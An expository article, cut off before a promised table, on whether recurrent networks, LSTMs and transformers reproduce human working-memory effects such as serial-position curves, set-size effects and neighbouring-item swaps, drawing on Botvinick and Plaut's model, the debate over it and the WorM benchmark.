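# Do neural sequence models reproduce human working-memory effects?

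## The human effects and how they are measured

Working memory is the ability to hold and use a few pieces of information for several seconds. People use it to remember a phone number long enough to dial it, or to keep the start of a long sentence in mind until they reach its verb. Psychologists have measured how it fails since the nineteenth century, mostly with lists of digits, letters or words, and the failures follow regular patterns. People remember the first and last items of a list better than the middle ones, make more errors on longer lists, and forget items when another task occupies them before the test.

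Neural sequence models are artificial neural networks whose input is an ordered series, such as the words of a text. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are one example. Like people, these models have to use what came early in a series when they respond later, so researchers now give them the same memory tasks and compare their curves with human ones. The result depends a good deal on the choice of task and score, because human curves change shape with both.

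### The tasks

In immediate serial recall, a participant sees or hears a list and then repeats it in its original order. The usual pace is one item every half second to one second, according to Hurlstone's (2023) handbook chapter *Serial Recall*. An item counts as correct only in its original position, so someone who hears F, K, R and answers F, R, K scores one, despite remembering all three letters. In a variant called order reconstruction, the items reappear in a scrambled order and the participant clicks on them in their original order, so there is no need to remember which items were on the list.

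Digit span is immediate serial recall with lists of digits that get longer until the person fails. The span is the longest list the person repeats correctly. In the backward version, a person who hears 4, 9, 2 has to answer 2, 9, 4, which requires rearranging the digits as well as remembering them.

In free recall, participants report the items of a list in any order. In a recognition test, they see a single probe and say whether it was on the list. Change detection is a similar task that uses visual displays. In the standard version, as described in HED's *Change Detection Task*, coloured squares appear for 100 to 500 milliseconds, then the screen goes blank for about 900 milliseconds. A second display follows, in which one square has a new colour on half the trials, and participants say whether anything changed.

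In other tasks, people must process information while remembering items. In complex span, a participant might see a word, check whether 3 + 4 = 8, see another word, check another sum, and at the end recall the words in order. The sums impose a cognitive load, which is the demand of other processing while items are held in memory. In memory updating, participants must replace the items they hold. For example, three boxes show 5, 2 and 7, then "+2" appears in the first box and "−1" in the third, so the correct final answer is 7, 2, 6.

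In the N-back task, letters appear one after another, and for each one the participant says whether it matches the letter N positions earlier. If N = 2 and the letters are B, T, B, K, K, the second B is a match. The second K is not, because the letter two positions before it is B. It is a lure, an item that repeats a letter at a nearby but wrong distance, in this case one position back. Participants who remember that a letter appeared recently, but not exactly how recently, mistake lures for matches. As N grows, participants must keep more letters in order and drop the oldest each time a new one arrives.

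### Serial position

The simplest measure of recall is accuracy by position, the proportion of trials on which people correctly recall the item at each position. Plotting this against position gives the serial-position curve. For free recall of a long list, the curve is roughly U-shaped because people recall the first items (the primacy effect) and the last items (the recency effect) better than those in the middle. The curve for immediate serial recall is lopsided. Hurlstone describes accuracy falling sharply from the first position onwards and rising only slightly at the last.

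Researchers long treated the two shapes as signs of two different memory mechanisms. Ward, Tan and Grenfell-Essam (2010), in *Examining the relationship between free recall and immediate serial recall*, suspected that the difference came from list length, because experimenters typically use five or six words for serial recall and ten to forty for free recall. They asked 55 people to freely recall lists of 1 to 15 words, presented at one word per second, without telling them in advance how long each list would be. With four words, the curve was flat, at 81% correct. With eight, the primacy and recency effects were about equal, and with fifteen, the recency effect was larger.

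They also recorded the probability of first recall, which is how often people begin with the item from each list position. With short lists, people nearly always started with the first word, although nothing required them to. As lists grew from four to six words, each extra word reduced the share of trials that started with the first word by about 17 percentage points, and people started instead with one of the last four words. Where they started affected the rest of their recall, as the results for six-word lists show.

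| Six-word lists, free recall | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Began with word 1, credit only for the right position | 1.00 | .63 | .42 | .33 | .17 | .13 |
| Began with word 1, credit for any order | 1.00 | .67 | .59 | .59 | .46 | .53 |
| Began with one of the last four words, credit for any order | .48 | .32 | .44 | .54 | .79 | .88 |

The top two rows show the same answers scored in two ways. Strict scoring gives a steep primacy curve, while lenient scoring gives a nearly flat line after the first word, whose score is 1.00 by definition. Differences in scoring alone can therefore distort a comparison between people and a model.

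In a second experiment, 20 people did free recall and another 20 had to write each word in its correct numbered row but could fill in the rows in any order. As lists grew longer, both groups shifted from starting with the first words to starting near the end of the list. At eight words, even the numbered-row group recalled the last words better than the first. So the usual finding that serial recall favors early words while free recall favors late ones comes at least partly from list length and the order in which people give their answers.

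The conditional response probability by lag also measures recall order. Lag is the distance in the list from the word just recalled to the word recalled next, so +1 means the following word on the list and −1 the preceding one. For each lag, researchers divide the number of times people made that jump by the number of times they could have made it. Ward and colleagues found a value of .50 for +1, against .19 for −1, .16 for +2 and .13 for −2. People therefore tended to move to nearby words, and more often forwards than backwards. Even in long lists, the +1 value stayed between .3 and .4.

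Most errors in serial recall are swaps between nearby positions. According to Hurlstone, items from outside the list, omissions and repetitions together make up about a fifth of errors. If the list is A, B, C and someone wrongly begins with B, the next answer is about twice as likely to be A as C. This ratio reverses in some experiments with lists of 10 to 19 words and looser rules about position.

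### Set size, and two scores for recognition

Set size is the number of items a person must hold at once, and the set-size effect is the fall in accuracy or precision as that number grows. In Ward and colleagues' free-recall experiment, the proportion of words recalled fell from .99 for a single word to .30 for fifteen, though the number recalled rose to about four and a half. When words counted only if they were placed in the correct row, the number recalled also fell, from 3.58 for a list of four to 2.52 for a list of fifteen.

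When people reproduce a remembered colour or angle on a continuous scale, their answers scatter more widely around the true value if the display contained more items. Jakob and colleagues (2023), in *Rate-distortion theory of neural coding and its implications for working memory*, count this loss of precision among the most basic findings about visual working memory.

The review *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* (2025) gives George Miller's original estimate of working-memory capacity, 7 ± 2 chunks, and Nelson Cowan's later revision to 4 ± 1. A chunk is whatever a person treats as one unit. Someone who hears 1, 9, 8, 4 and thinks of the novel *1984* holds one chunk. Because people can group digits this way, a digit span of seven is compatible with a capacity of about four chunks.

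In recognition, change detection and N-back tasks, accuracy alone can mislead because people differ in how readily they answer "match". To separate memory from this bias, researchers use a sensitivity measure, d', calculated from two rates. The hit rate is the share of true matches that a person calls a match, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-matches that they call a match. d' is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion to the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. A participant with 90% hits and 10% false alarms has a d' of 1.28 − (−1.28), or about 2.6. A participant who answers "match" 80% of the time regardless of what appears has a d' of 0, which is chance performance.

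Cowan's K turns the same rates into a number of items:

K = (hit rate + correct rejection rate − 1) × set size

The correct rejection rate is 1 minus the false-alarm rate, so the bracket equals the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. The formula assumes that a person who holds K of S items has a K/S chance of holding the tested item, in which case they answer correctly. Otherwise, they guess "match" with probability g. The hit rate is then K/S + (1 − K/S)g, and the false-alarm rate is (1 − K/S)g. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate removes the guesses and leaves K/S.

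Boran, Fedele and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset of human medial temporal lobe neurons, scalp and intracranial EEG*, supply numbers to try it on. Nine epilepsy patients, who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons, saw four, six or eight consonants for two seconds, waited three seconds, and then judged whether a single letter had been among them. They were correct on 98.5% of trials with four letters, 90.5% with six and 84.7% with eight. If matches and non-matches were equally common, overall accuracy p is the average of the two rates, and the formula shortens to K = (2p − 1) × set size:

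- four letters: (2 × 0.985 − 1) × 4 = 3.9
- six letters: (2 × 0.905 − 1) × 6 = 4.9
- eight letters: (2 × 0.847 − 1) × 8 = 5.6

Accuracy falls while K rises. K cannot exceed the set size, so the first value shows only that four letters were easy, and the series does not show the levelling off that a fixed capacity would require. Boran and colleagues report a mean K of 6.8, higher than all three values, without showing how they averaged. Combining their overall rates for matches and non-matches (90.2% and 93.1%) with the largest set size would give 6.7. They may have done something similar, but that would apply rates raised by the easier trials to the eight-letter trials.

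The formula also suits some tasks better than others. It assumes that a person who remembers the relevant item can also answer correctly on non-match trials. That makes sense when one square reappears in its old place with a new colour. But when the test item is a letter that was never on the list, a person who remembers five of the eight letters cannot rule out that it was one of the other three. If people must guess on every non-match, the appropriate formula divides the hit rate minus the false alarm rate by the correct rejection rate, then multiplies by set size. With hit and correct rejection rates both at 84.7%, this raises the eight-letter estimate from 5.6 to 6.6.

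### Distraction and delay

The retention interval is the delay, or the intervening material, between study and test. Experimenters often fill it with counting, arithmetic or reading aloud, partly to stop participants from rehearsing the list. Without rehearsal, short-term memory lasts about 15 to 20 seconds, according to *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*. Distracting tasks usually make recall worse, whether they come after the whole list or between items, as in complex span.

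In free recall, a filled delay before the test removes much of the recency effect but leaves primacy largely intact. Some kinds of load, however, don't reduce the recency effect. Ward and colleagues recount experiments from the 1970s in which Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch had people study 16 words while keeping six digits in mind, and the advantage for the last words was as large as it was without the digits. That advantage should have shrunk if the digits and the final words had been competing for the same small store.

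An empty delay has less certain effects. Visual memory typically gets worse as the delay lengthens, but Jakob and colleagues note that the effect is unreliable in some experiments and that its causes are disputed. The gap between trials also matters. In one colour-memory experiment they model, people did about equally well when the delay and the gap were both short and when both were long, and memory could even be better after a longer delay if the gap was longer too.

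In *Benchmarks for models of short term and working memory*, Oberauer, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2018) published a list of findings that a theory of working memory should reproduce, each graded A, B or C by how well established it is. According to *A cognitive nose?* (2025), an article on memory for smells, the list came out of two expert workshops and a survey of researchers. Not everyone accepts the selection, and all of its evidence comes from verbal and visuospatial material. Still, it gives modelers a common set of findings to test against, which they did not choose to favor their own models.

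### Why people forget

There are three competing explanations of the capacity limit. According to the decay account, memories fade within seconds unless the person rehearses them, so capacity is the amount a person can rehearse before it fades. According to resource accounts, everything in working memory shares a limited resource. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* (2024) contrasts two versions of this idea. In the "slots" version, each item takes one of about four places, and people guess about the rest. In the continuous version, people can store any number of items, but each is stored less precisely than it would be alone. According to the interference account, capacity is limited because items disrupt one another, and memories neither fade by themselves nor draw on a limited resource.

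In *What Limits Working Memory Capacity?* (2016), Oberauer, Farrell and two co-authors compared three explanations, decay, a resource limit and interference, against the evidence on set size, distraction and individual differences. They judged decay untenable, at least for verbal material. A resource limit remained possible but had trouble explaining several findings. Interference fitted best, though it had difficulties too. A later experiment, reported in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings* (Oberauer, 2019), supports a similar conclusion. It tested people on randomly chosen words from lists of varying length. As lists grew, people increasingly confused the correct word with another from the same list, but very rarely chose a word from outside it. They still knew which words they had seen but had lost track of where each one belonged. This is hard to explain with any theory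 in which the words themselves fade.

Rehearsal is one possible explanation for why people recall the first items so well. In *Rehearsal Processes in Free Recall*, an early study from Stanford, participants rehearsed aloud into a tape recorder as the words appeared. They repeated the first words most, and the more they had repeated a word, the more often they recalled it. They were also good at recalling words they had rehearsed just before the test, which would account for recency.

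Another answer is a primacy gradient, which many computer models of serial recall include. The first item gets the strongest activation and each later one a little less. At recall, the person produces the strongest item, suppresses it, and moves on to the next strongest. Since neighbours have similar strengths, a little noise can swap them. The gradient also explains why someone recalling the list A, B, C who wrongly starts with B tends to produce A next, because A is still the strongest item left. Under chaining, the oldest theory of serial order, each item cues the next, so C should follow B.

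### How sequence models hold the past

A recurrent network reads a sequence step by step and carries a fixed-size state forward. If xₜ is the item at step t and hₜ the state, a row of perhaps a few hundred numbers, then

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

where f is a function that the network acquires in training. By the end of a list the network has only the last state to answer from. Whatever it needs from the first item must have survived every update since. The two common refinements, LSTM and GRU, add gates that control what the network keeps. In a GRU the new state is (1 − zₜ)hₜ₋₁ + zₜcₜ, where cₜ is the candidate new content and the gate zₜ lies between 0 and 1. A gate near 0 preserves the old number, and a gate near 1 overwrites it.

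A state-space model also compresses the past into a fixed-size state, but updates it by a mainly linear rule, hₜ = Ahₜ₋₁ + Bxₜ, which makes its forgetting easy to follow. Each later step multiplies an item's contribution by A. If A is simply 0.9, 35% of the original contribution remains after ten steps and 12% after twenty. Mamba, the best-known recent model of this family, adjusts the rule according to the current input, so it can learn to retain some items and forget others.

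A transformer has no such bottleneck. It computes a separate set of numbers for every position in the input and keeps them all. When it produces an answer, attention gives each position access to all earlier ones. The network compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position, converts the comparisons into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to average the contents of those positions. The model also receives information about each item's place in the order. The only hard limit is the length of input the model accepts, called its context window.

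One might predict from these designs that the first two families forget somewhat as people do, and that transformers do not. In the first two, each new item changes the same numbers that hold the old ones, so a longer list or a filled retention interval should impair memory, especially for early items. In a transformer, the filler leaves the earlier entries unchanged.

Both halves of the prediction could be wrong, however. A digit takes about 3.3 bits to store, and a state of 256 numbers at 16 bits each has 4,096 bits, in principle enough for more than 1,200 digits. If a recurrent network with a state of that size starts to fail at seven digits, the size is not the reason, and the explanation has to be sought in how the network learned to use its state. A transformer keeps every item, but it still has to attend to the right one, and each added item is another that its attention weights could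 fall on instead.

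## A recurrent network trained on immediate serial recall

Until the mid-2000s, researchers mostly built their neural-network models of serial recall by hand, deciding what each unit stood for and how the parts were connected, then checking whether the network made human-like errors. For example, the network in Burgess's *A solvable connectionist model of immediate recall of ordered lists* (1994) implements the articulatory loop (or phonological loop), Alan Baddeley's proposal that people keep words in mind as speech sounds and refresh them by silently repeating them. It has units for words, units for phonemes (individual speech sounds), and a context signal, which is a pattern of activity that changes over time. As each word arrives, the network links it to the current state of the signal. At recall, the network replays the signal from the beginning, and each state retrieves the word linked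 to it. Because neighbouring states are similar, a little noise makes neighbouring words swap places.

Human-like swaps are therefore partly built into the design. In *Short-term memory for serial order*, Botvinick and Plaut (2006) instead trained a general-purpose recurrent network to repeat lists of letters, without a context signal or any other special mechanism for order, and compared its errors with people's.

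### The network and its training

The network has three layers. In the input layer there are 27 units, one for each letter of the alphabet and one that signals that it is time to recall. The output layer also has 27, one for each letter and one that marks the end of the list. Between them are 200 hidden units, whose activity is the network's state. Each hidden unit receives connections from the input layer, from the hidden layer itself and from the output layer, so its activity depends on the current letter, the previous state and whatever the network has just produced. In symbols,

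hₜ = σ(Uxₜ + Whₜ₋₁ + Vyₜ₋₁)

yₜ = softmax(Rhₜ)

where xₜ and hₜ are again the input and the state at step t, yₜ is the output, and U, W, V and R are the connection weights. The function σ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1, and softmax turns the output into positive values that add up to 1. The letter with the largest value is the network's answer.

Training changes the network's weights, but they stay fixed during a test. The weights store what the network has learned over all its training, while the current list is stored only as activity in the hidden layer. This is a fairly natural way to separate long-term from short-term memory.

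Each training cycle presented nine lists, growing from one letter to nine. After each list, an algorithm called backpropagation through time traced the recall errors back through the earlier steps and adjusted every weight slightly to reduce them. Training took about a million lists, far too few for the network to have memorised its answers. The roughly 110,000 six-letter lists, for example, covered fewer than one in a thousand of the more than 165 million ways to choose and order six different letters.

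Botvinick and Plaut stopped training when the network was about as accurate as people. In *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information in a selective manner?*, Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015) later followed much the same procedure and stopped at 50% accuracy on lists of six, which they describe as roughly human. The network's overall accuracy is therefore not evidence that it works like a person. The informative results are how accuracy changes with list length, where in the list the errors fall and which wrong letters the network produces.

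### One list, step by step

Suppose the list is K, A, F. At step 1, the K unit in the input layer turns on and produces a pattern of activity in the hidden layer. At step 2, the K unit turns off and the A unit turns on, so the new hidden pattern has to represent A while preserving K. At step 3, the F unit turns on, and the same 200 hidden units now have to represent all three letters and their order.

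At step 4 the recall cue comes on, and the network has to produce K from the hidden state alone. At step 5 the cue is still the only input, but the output layer feeds back the K that the network just produced. This feedback changes the hidden state so that A becomes the strongest output. The network produces F at step 6, and the end-of-list unit comes on at step 7.

The network can make an error without losing much information. If the state at step 5 slightly favours F over A, the network answers K, F. The state still holds A, which has not yet been output, so the network may well output it next, which would complete a swap of the two letters.

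### The human effects it reproduced

The network's accuracy fell as lists grew longer. Within a list, it recalled the first letters best and showed a smaller advantage for the last, as people do in immediate serial recall. When it misplaced a letter, it usually put it in a position next to the correct one. Botvinick and Plaut count these effects among the benchmark characteristics of serial recall that the model accounts for. The effects do little to distinguish it from other models, though, since Burgess's network and several other hand-built models also produce them.

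Confusion between similar items is a harder test. People often mix up letters whose names rhyme, such as B, D and G. In the list B, K, D, R, G, Y, rhyming letters alternate with letters that sound distinct. If each letter cues the next, as in chaining, people should recall K and R poorly because the letters before them, B and D, are easy to confuse. People do confuse B, D and G, but they recall K, R and Y about as well as in a list with no rhymes, so accuracy plotted by position forms a zigzag.

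Botvinick and Plaut's network produced that zigzag when letters that sounded alike had overlapping codes. Many researchers had taken the pattern as evidence against recurrent networks in general, because they assumed that any network that feeds its state forward must be a kind of chain. That assumption was wrong because the state at recall carries information about the whole list, so the network doesn't depend on the previous letter to find the next.

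The network's fit to human recall is most disputed for the influence of familiar sequences. People recall a string of letters better if its neighbouring letters often occur together in their language, as T and H do in English. The network showed a similar advantage for letter pairs that were common in its training lists, an effect that competing models at the time did not account for. Bowers, Damian and Davis (2009), in *A Fundamental Limitation of the Conjunctive Codes Learned in PDP Models*, ran the model and found it too sensitive to such regularities. (PDP, or parallel distributed processing, is an older name for neural-network modelling of the mind.) A modified version did better but still had important failures. The size of the effect presumably also depends on how regular the training lists are, which the modeller chooses, so an exaggerated effect could come from the training as well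 as from the way the network stores lists.

### Item and position in one code

After training, the hidden layer represents letters and positions jointly, in what psychologists call a conjunctive code. For the list K, A, F, it combines a pattern for K in position 1, another for A in position 2 and a third for F in position 3. The pattern for A in position 2 overlaps with the pattern for A in position 3 but is not identical to it. There are 234 combinations of 26 letters and nine positions but only 200 hidden units, so the network could not give each combination its own unit.

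The overlap gives a simple explanation of why neighbouring items swap. If the pattern for A in position 2 is closer to the pattern for A in position 3 than to the pattern for A in position 6, a small error in the network's state will more often shift A by one place than by four.

Models with a separate context signal also produce swaps between neighbouring items, but they use a single code for A and store its position by temporarily linking that code to a state of the signal. At recall, each item becomes active in proportion to the similarity between its own context and the current one. If this similarity is 1 for the same position, 0.6 for adjacent positions and 0.3 for positions two apart, cueing position 1 of the list K, A, F gives K a strength of 1, A 0.6 and F 0.3. Cueing position 2 gives A 1 and both of its neighbours 0.6. Noise then causes swaps between neighbours. Because both kinds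 of model produce these swaps, we cannot tell from them which kind of code people use.

Familiar sequences and unfamiliar items distinguish the two kinds of code better. With a conjunctive code, training can link T-in-position-1 to H-in-position-2, which makes the sequence easier to recall. Context models lack such links unless someone adds them. But a context model can immediately put any item it has a code for into any position, because the item's code is the same in every position. A network with conjunctive codes must first have learned a suitable pattern for that item in that position.

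Another design, proposed by the psychologist Gordon Logan in 2021, uses a fading record of the items so far as the context. Osth and Hurlstone, in *Do item-dependent context representations underlie serial order in cognition?*, questioned whether this kind of context is enough. One problem is that when people wrongly recall an item from the previous list, they tend to put it in the position it had there. The items before that position differ between the two lists, so people must also represent the position itself in some way. A conjunctive code does represent position, but it could produce this error only if some trace of the earlier list survived into the new one.

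### The objection and the replies

Bowers, Damian and Davis's main objection is that conjunctive codes might have difficulty with new combinations. If the network has learned A-in-position-2 and A-in-position-3 as different patterns, then practice with A in those positions may not help with A in position 1. People seem to have no such trouble, since someone who has never heard a phone number beginning with 9 can repeat one without practice. When certain letters never appeared in certain positions during training, the network had trouble recalling them there, and Bowers, Damian and Davis attributed this to the conjunctive code itself.

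They also tested the network on a letter it had never seen in training. This test would make little sense in the original network, because each letter has its own input unit, and a unit that is never active in training has no useful connections. They therefore gave each letter a random pattern of five active units out of 26 and trained the network on 25 of the 26 patterns. It recalled more than half of the six-letter lists of familiar letters. When a list contained the new letter in any position, accuracy was close to zero, and the network mostly failed even when the new letter was the whole list.

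In their reply, Botvinick and Plaut replaced letters with syllables. Each syllable had an opening consonant, a vowel and a closing consonant, with ten possibilities for each, which gives 1,000 syllables. They trained a network with 75 hidden units on lists of one to three syllables, using 999 of the 1,000, and it recalled lists that contained the syllable left out of training.

This test is much easier than the one with the new letter. The missing syllable's opening consonant, vowel and closing consonant each occur in the same place in 99 trained syllables, and any two of them occur together in nine. Each sound has also appeared in every list position, because the training lists are random. The simulation shows that the network can combine familiar sounds in a new way, but it doesn't test the original objection, which was about whether the network can use a familiar sound in a list position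 where that sound has never occurred.

Both sides then published postscripts. Bowers, Damian and Davis subtitled their *Postscript* (2009) "More problems", but the network did fairly well in one of its two new simulations. They trained it on 500 of 600 possible syllables, in lists of up to nine, and it recalled trained and untrained syllables at similar rates. So the success did not depend on leaving out only one syllable in a thousand, or on very short lists. Botvinick and Plaut considered both simulations in their own *Postscript* and concluded that the critique did little to challenge their model.

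In the postscripts, the two sides also disagreed about the neural evidence. Botvinick and Plaut had supported their code by citing neurons that respond to a particular item in a particular position. Their critics replied that the same studies often found other neurons that responded to an item in any position, or to a position regardless of the item. Both codes work, and a trained network shows only that a code would work, so no simulation can settle the disagreement.

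### Small and large vocabularies

Similar networks had failed completely with a new letter but succeeded with new syllables. Bowers, Vankov and colleagues suspected that the size of the training vocabulary explained the difference, so they varied it. From a set of 1,000 possible three-sound words, they used 30 to train one network and 300 to train another. Each network had 200 hidden units and was trained on lists of one to nine words. They stopped training each network when it reached 50% accuracy on lists of six familiar words, then tested it on words it had never seen. The network trained on 300 words recalled new words nearly as well as familiar ones, while the network trained on 30 failed almost completely with new words.

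Much of the network's failure on new words came from having to hold several words at once. Bowers, Vankov and colleagues tested whether the 30-word vocabulary contained too little information by training the same kind of network on the same words one at a time, without lists. Once it had learned those words, it also got 59% of the new words right, and 81% with longer training. The 30 words therefore contained enough information for considerable generalisation, even though they include at most 30 of the 100 possible pairs of opening consonant and vowel, and a new word usually contains a pair absent from training.

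Holding several patterns in one set of units creates an ambiguity known as the superposition catastrophe. Suppose A activates units 1 and 2, B activates 3 and 4, C activates 1 and 3, and D activates 2 and 4. If A and B are active together, all four units are on, but C and D together would produce exactly the same result. Botvinick and Plaut had recognised this problem in 2006. Their explanation was that the network resolves an ambiguous state by favouring whichever list is most likely given its training. In terms of probability, it behaves as if it were choosing the list L with the highest value of

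p(L | h) ∝ p(h | L) × p(L)

where h is the hidden state. The first factor on the right is how well the list explains the state, and the second is how common such lists were in training. The second factor helps with familiar sequences and works against new items. If a new word explains the state twice as well as a familiar one, but the familiar word is a hundred times more likely beforehand, the familiar word wins by fifty to one.

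With a larger vocabulary, a greater number of familiar lists fit any one state, so this preference becomes less useful. Bowers, Vankov and colleagues argue that the network must then use a different code, with units that each respond to a single phoneme. They looked for such units by presenting all 1,000 words and recording the activity of every hidden unit. A unit's selectivity for the phoneme K, for example, is its lowest activity for any word with K minus its highest activity for any word without K. A score of 1 means that the unit is fully on for every word with K and off for all others. They also repeated the three simulations from the 2009 exchange and measured the units the same way.

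| Simulation | Items used in training | Longest list | Recall of new items | Units with selectivity above .5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowers, Damian and Davis, letters | 25 of 26 | 9 | Near zero | 0 |
| Botvinick and Plaut's reply | 999 of 1,000 | 3 | Succeeded | 18 |
| Bowers, Damian and Davis, postscript | 500 of 600 | 9 | Similar to trained items | 12 |
| Bowers, Vankov and colleagues, small vocabulary | 30 of 1,000 | 9 | Near zero | 0 |
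| Bowers, Vankov and colleagues, large vocabulary | 300 of 1,000 | 9 | Close to trained items | 14 |

The pattern across the five simulations is consistent, and five reruns of the vocabulary experiment gave similar results. However, the networks in the last two rows differed in training length as well as vocabulary size. The large-vocabulary network needed 15 million training trials to meet the stopping rule, while the small-vocabulary network needed only 3 million. To check whether hard or long training is enough to produce selective units, Bowers, Vankov and colleagues made single-word learning harder by cutting the hidden layer to as few as ten units. Even after 10 million trials, no unit had a selectivity above .5. This makes long training an unlikely explanation for the selective units, although none of these control networks had to remember a list.

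It is less clear whether the network relies on its selective units for recall. When the researchers switched off one unit at a time, words without its phoneme were almost unaffected, while words with the phoneme failed about 25% of the time on average, a large effect for one unit out of 200. But the effect varied enormously, and a unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of it. Removing one unit for the vowel "i", with a selectivity of .42, made every word with that vowel fail, while removing another, with a selectivity of .99, had no effect. Perhaps the first unit could compensate for the loss of the second. But "x" had only one selective unit, and the network still recalled every word with "x" after losing that unit, so some of the information must have been spread over less selective units.

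The recordings also leave open how the network represents position. Each of the 1,000 words was presented alone, so it was always the first word of its list. A unit that responded to K in these tests could represent K anywhere or only K in the first word. Units that ignored position could not do the task by themselves, because they would respond identically to "bap, dit" and "dit, bap", which contain the same phonemes. So the network must keep track of position somehow, perhaps in how strongly the same units respond or in the activity of others. Finding out would require recording the same units while presenting a word at different positions in the list.

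I would not call either vocabulary network fully human-like in its handling of new words.

People remember real words better than made-up ones, but they can easily repeat a short made-up list such as "blip, blap". The small-vocabulary network could not do this, and the large-vocabulary network showed little of the human advantage for familiar words. The larger vocabulary is still the fairer comparison, because an adult knows many thousands of words built from a few dozen sounds.

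### Later networks

The vocabulary result suggests that anyone repeating Botvinick and Plaut's experiment should treat the training set as part of the model. Stordeur did this on a small scale in a 2025 master's thesis at the University of Liège. The thesis describes a recurrent network trained on serial recall only until it reached human accuracy, with the number of training sequences varied to keep it from overfitting to particular ones. The network reproduced several of the usual human effects. This supports the earlier finding that such a network can show human-like recall, but Stordeur did not test the disputed case, in which an item appears in a position it never occupied during training.

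Machine learning researchers normally train a network to perform as well as it can, rather than stopping at human accuracy. Gated networks such as LSTMs, which the WorM benchmark tests on a visual form of serial recall, can therefore differ from Botvinick and Plaut's network in training goal as well as architecture.

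## The WorM benchmark: design and serial-position results

In *Decoding the Enigma*, Sikarwar and Zhang (2023) trained twelve networks on ten tasks at once, whereas Botvinick and Plaut built one network for one task. The ten tasks all come from human experiments and make up a benchmark called WorM (for "working memory"). Sikarwar and Zhang aimed for the highest accuracy each network could reach and never used human data in training, so if a network recalls the first and last items of a list best, it was not fitted to do so.

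### Tasks, models and human data

The tasks include change detection, complex span and memory updating, all with simple images such as grids and coloured bars, as well as the visual form of serial recall described below. For each task, Sikarwar and Zhang generated 86,400 trials for training, 9,600 for tuning and 9,600 for testing. Each of the five versions of change detection has its own trials, so the networks learned from 14 sets of trials, with about 1.2 million training trials in total.

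The models are a plain recurrent network (RNN), a GRU, an LSTM and a transformer, each in sizes 96, 256 and 1,024. Size means the number of hidden units in the recurrent networks, so LSTM-256 has 256 hidden units, and the number of values that represent each input step in the transformer. The smallest model has 1.8 million adjustable weights and the largest, transformer-1024, has 20 million.

At each step, every model passes a 32 by 32 pixel image through an image encoder, a convolutional network that picks out local visual features such as edges. The encoder turns the image into a list of numbers, Fₜ. The same encoder is used for all ten tasks and is trained with the rest of the model. Sikarwar and Zhang also tried an encoder already trained on photographs, but its features did not transfer to their artificial images.

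The image does not always reveal which task is under way. Two of the tasks, for example, begin with the same kind of green patterns and differ only in the test. The model therefore also receives a task embedding, a set of 14 numbers that identifies the task and that the model learns during training. For a recurrent network, one step looks like this:

aₜ = [Fₜ, m]

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, aₜ)

yₜ = softmax(Ohₜ)

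Here m is the task embedding, hₜ the state and yₜ the answer. Each task has its own output weights O, while all tasks share the encoder and the recurrent layer. Each training batch contained ten trials from each of the 14 sets, and training adjusted the weights to reduce the combined error on the steps that required an answer.

Sikarwar and Zhang took the human results from the original studies rather than testing people themselves. Those studies measured time in milliseconds, but a network has only steps, so they counted each stimulus as one step. A step corresponds to 1,550 milliseconds in visual serial recall and 750 in spatial free recall. In change detection, it corresponds to 100 milliseconds while the display is visible and 150 during the blank delay.

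These durations have no effect on a network, which would compute the same thing if each step stood for twice as long. But a person can use a second and a half to name a pattern or go back over earlier ones, while a recurrent network updates its state once.

### One trial of visual serial recall

Lists range from two to nine patterns. With a list of four, the network sees one pattern at a time in steps 1 to 4, each a 6 × 6 grid with half of its cells green. At step 5, a test image shows all four patterns at random places among nine possible locations, leaving the other five blank. The network has to pick the location of the first pattern at step 5, the second at step 6, and so on through step 8.

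This is the order reconstruction variant of serial recall. Hurlstone explains that researchers need it for abstract patterns because people have no natural way to reproduce one, the way they can say or write a letter. The network does not have to redraw the patterns either, but it must retain enough of each one to recognise it and identify when it appeared.

There are about nine billion ways to fill half of a 36-cell grid, so nearly every test pattern is new to the network. This is relevant to the dispute over Botvinick and Plaut's model, which centred on items the model had not learned in a given position. However, every individual cell has appeared in every list position during training, so in this respect the task is more like the easier test with new syllables than the one with a new letter.

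Unlike Botvinick and Plaut's network, the WorM networks do not receive their own answers as input during recall, so a recurrent network's state must also encode how many patterns the network has already placed.

In a list of L patterns, each pattern is due for recall L steps after it appears. With four patterns, the first appears at step 1 and is due at step 5, and the last appears at step 4 and is due at step 8. If memories faded by a fixed fraction at every step, longer lists would be harder, but every position within a list would be equally hard. A primacy or recency effect must therefore have some other cause.

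### The curves

Sikarwar and Zhang's main example, LSTM-256, became less accurate as lists grew from two patterns to nine, and it recalled the first and last patterns better than the middle ones. The primacy effect was stronger than the recency effect. In lists of nine, for instance, accuracy was higher at position 1 than at position 9. Both effects were minimal with three patterns and clear with seven.

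The human data come from *Serial report and item recognition of novel visual patterns* (Avons, 1998), in which people reported the order of short series of patterns. The serial-position curves were markedly bowed, much like those for words or letters. Sikarwar and Zhang conclude that the LSTM approximates the human trends qualitatively, though not necessarily quantitatively. They also warn against comparing absolute accuracies, because people and networks differ in how they learn, what they have seen before and how they experience time.

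Guessing could explain some of the fall in accuracy with list length. Sikarwar and Zhang give the chance level as 11%, or one in nine locations. But a network that has learned only to avoid the blank locations would be right 50% of the time with two patterns, 33% with three, and 11% only with nine. This kind of guessing is equally successful at every list position, so it cannot cause differences in accuracy within a list. If the network also avoids locations it has already chosen, though, it has fewer options left at the end, so some of the recency effect could come from elimination rather than better memory for the last pattern.

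Three further experiments with LSTM-256 tested whether the effects depend on the details of training:

- In the first, words replaced the patterns. Sikarwar and Zhang drew them at random from a collection of about three million words and phrases, each represented by 300 numbers.
- In the second, the word lists had up to 16 items.
- In the third, the network learned visual serial recall alone, without the other nine tasks.

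Primacy and recency appeared in all three experiments, so they are not specific to grid patterns or a by-product of learning ten tasks together. In these experiments, primacy was already prominent in short lists and recency emerged only in longer ones, whereas in the main experiment both were minimal in short lists. All three experiments used the same architecture and size, so they provide little evidence about recurrent networks in general.

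Sikarwar and Zhang report that the transformers showed neither primacy nor recency and were less accurate than the GRUs and LSTMs. The scores in the next table suggest a less interesting reason for the missing human-like pattern than attention keeping every earlier step available.

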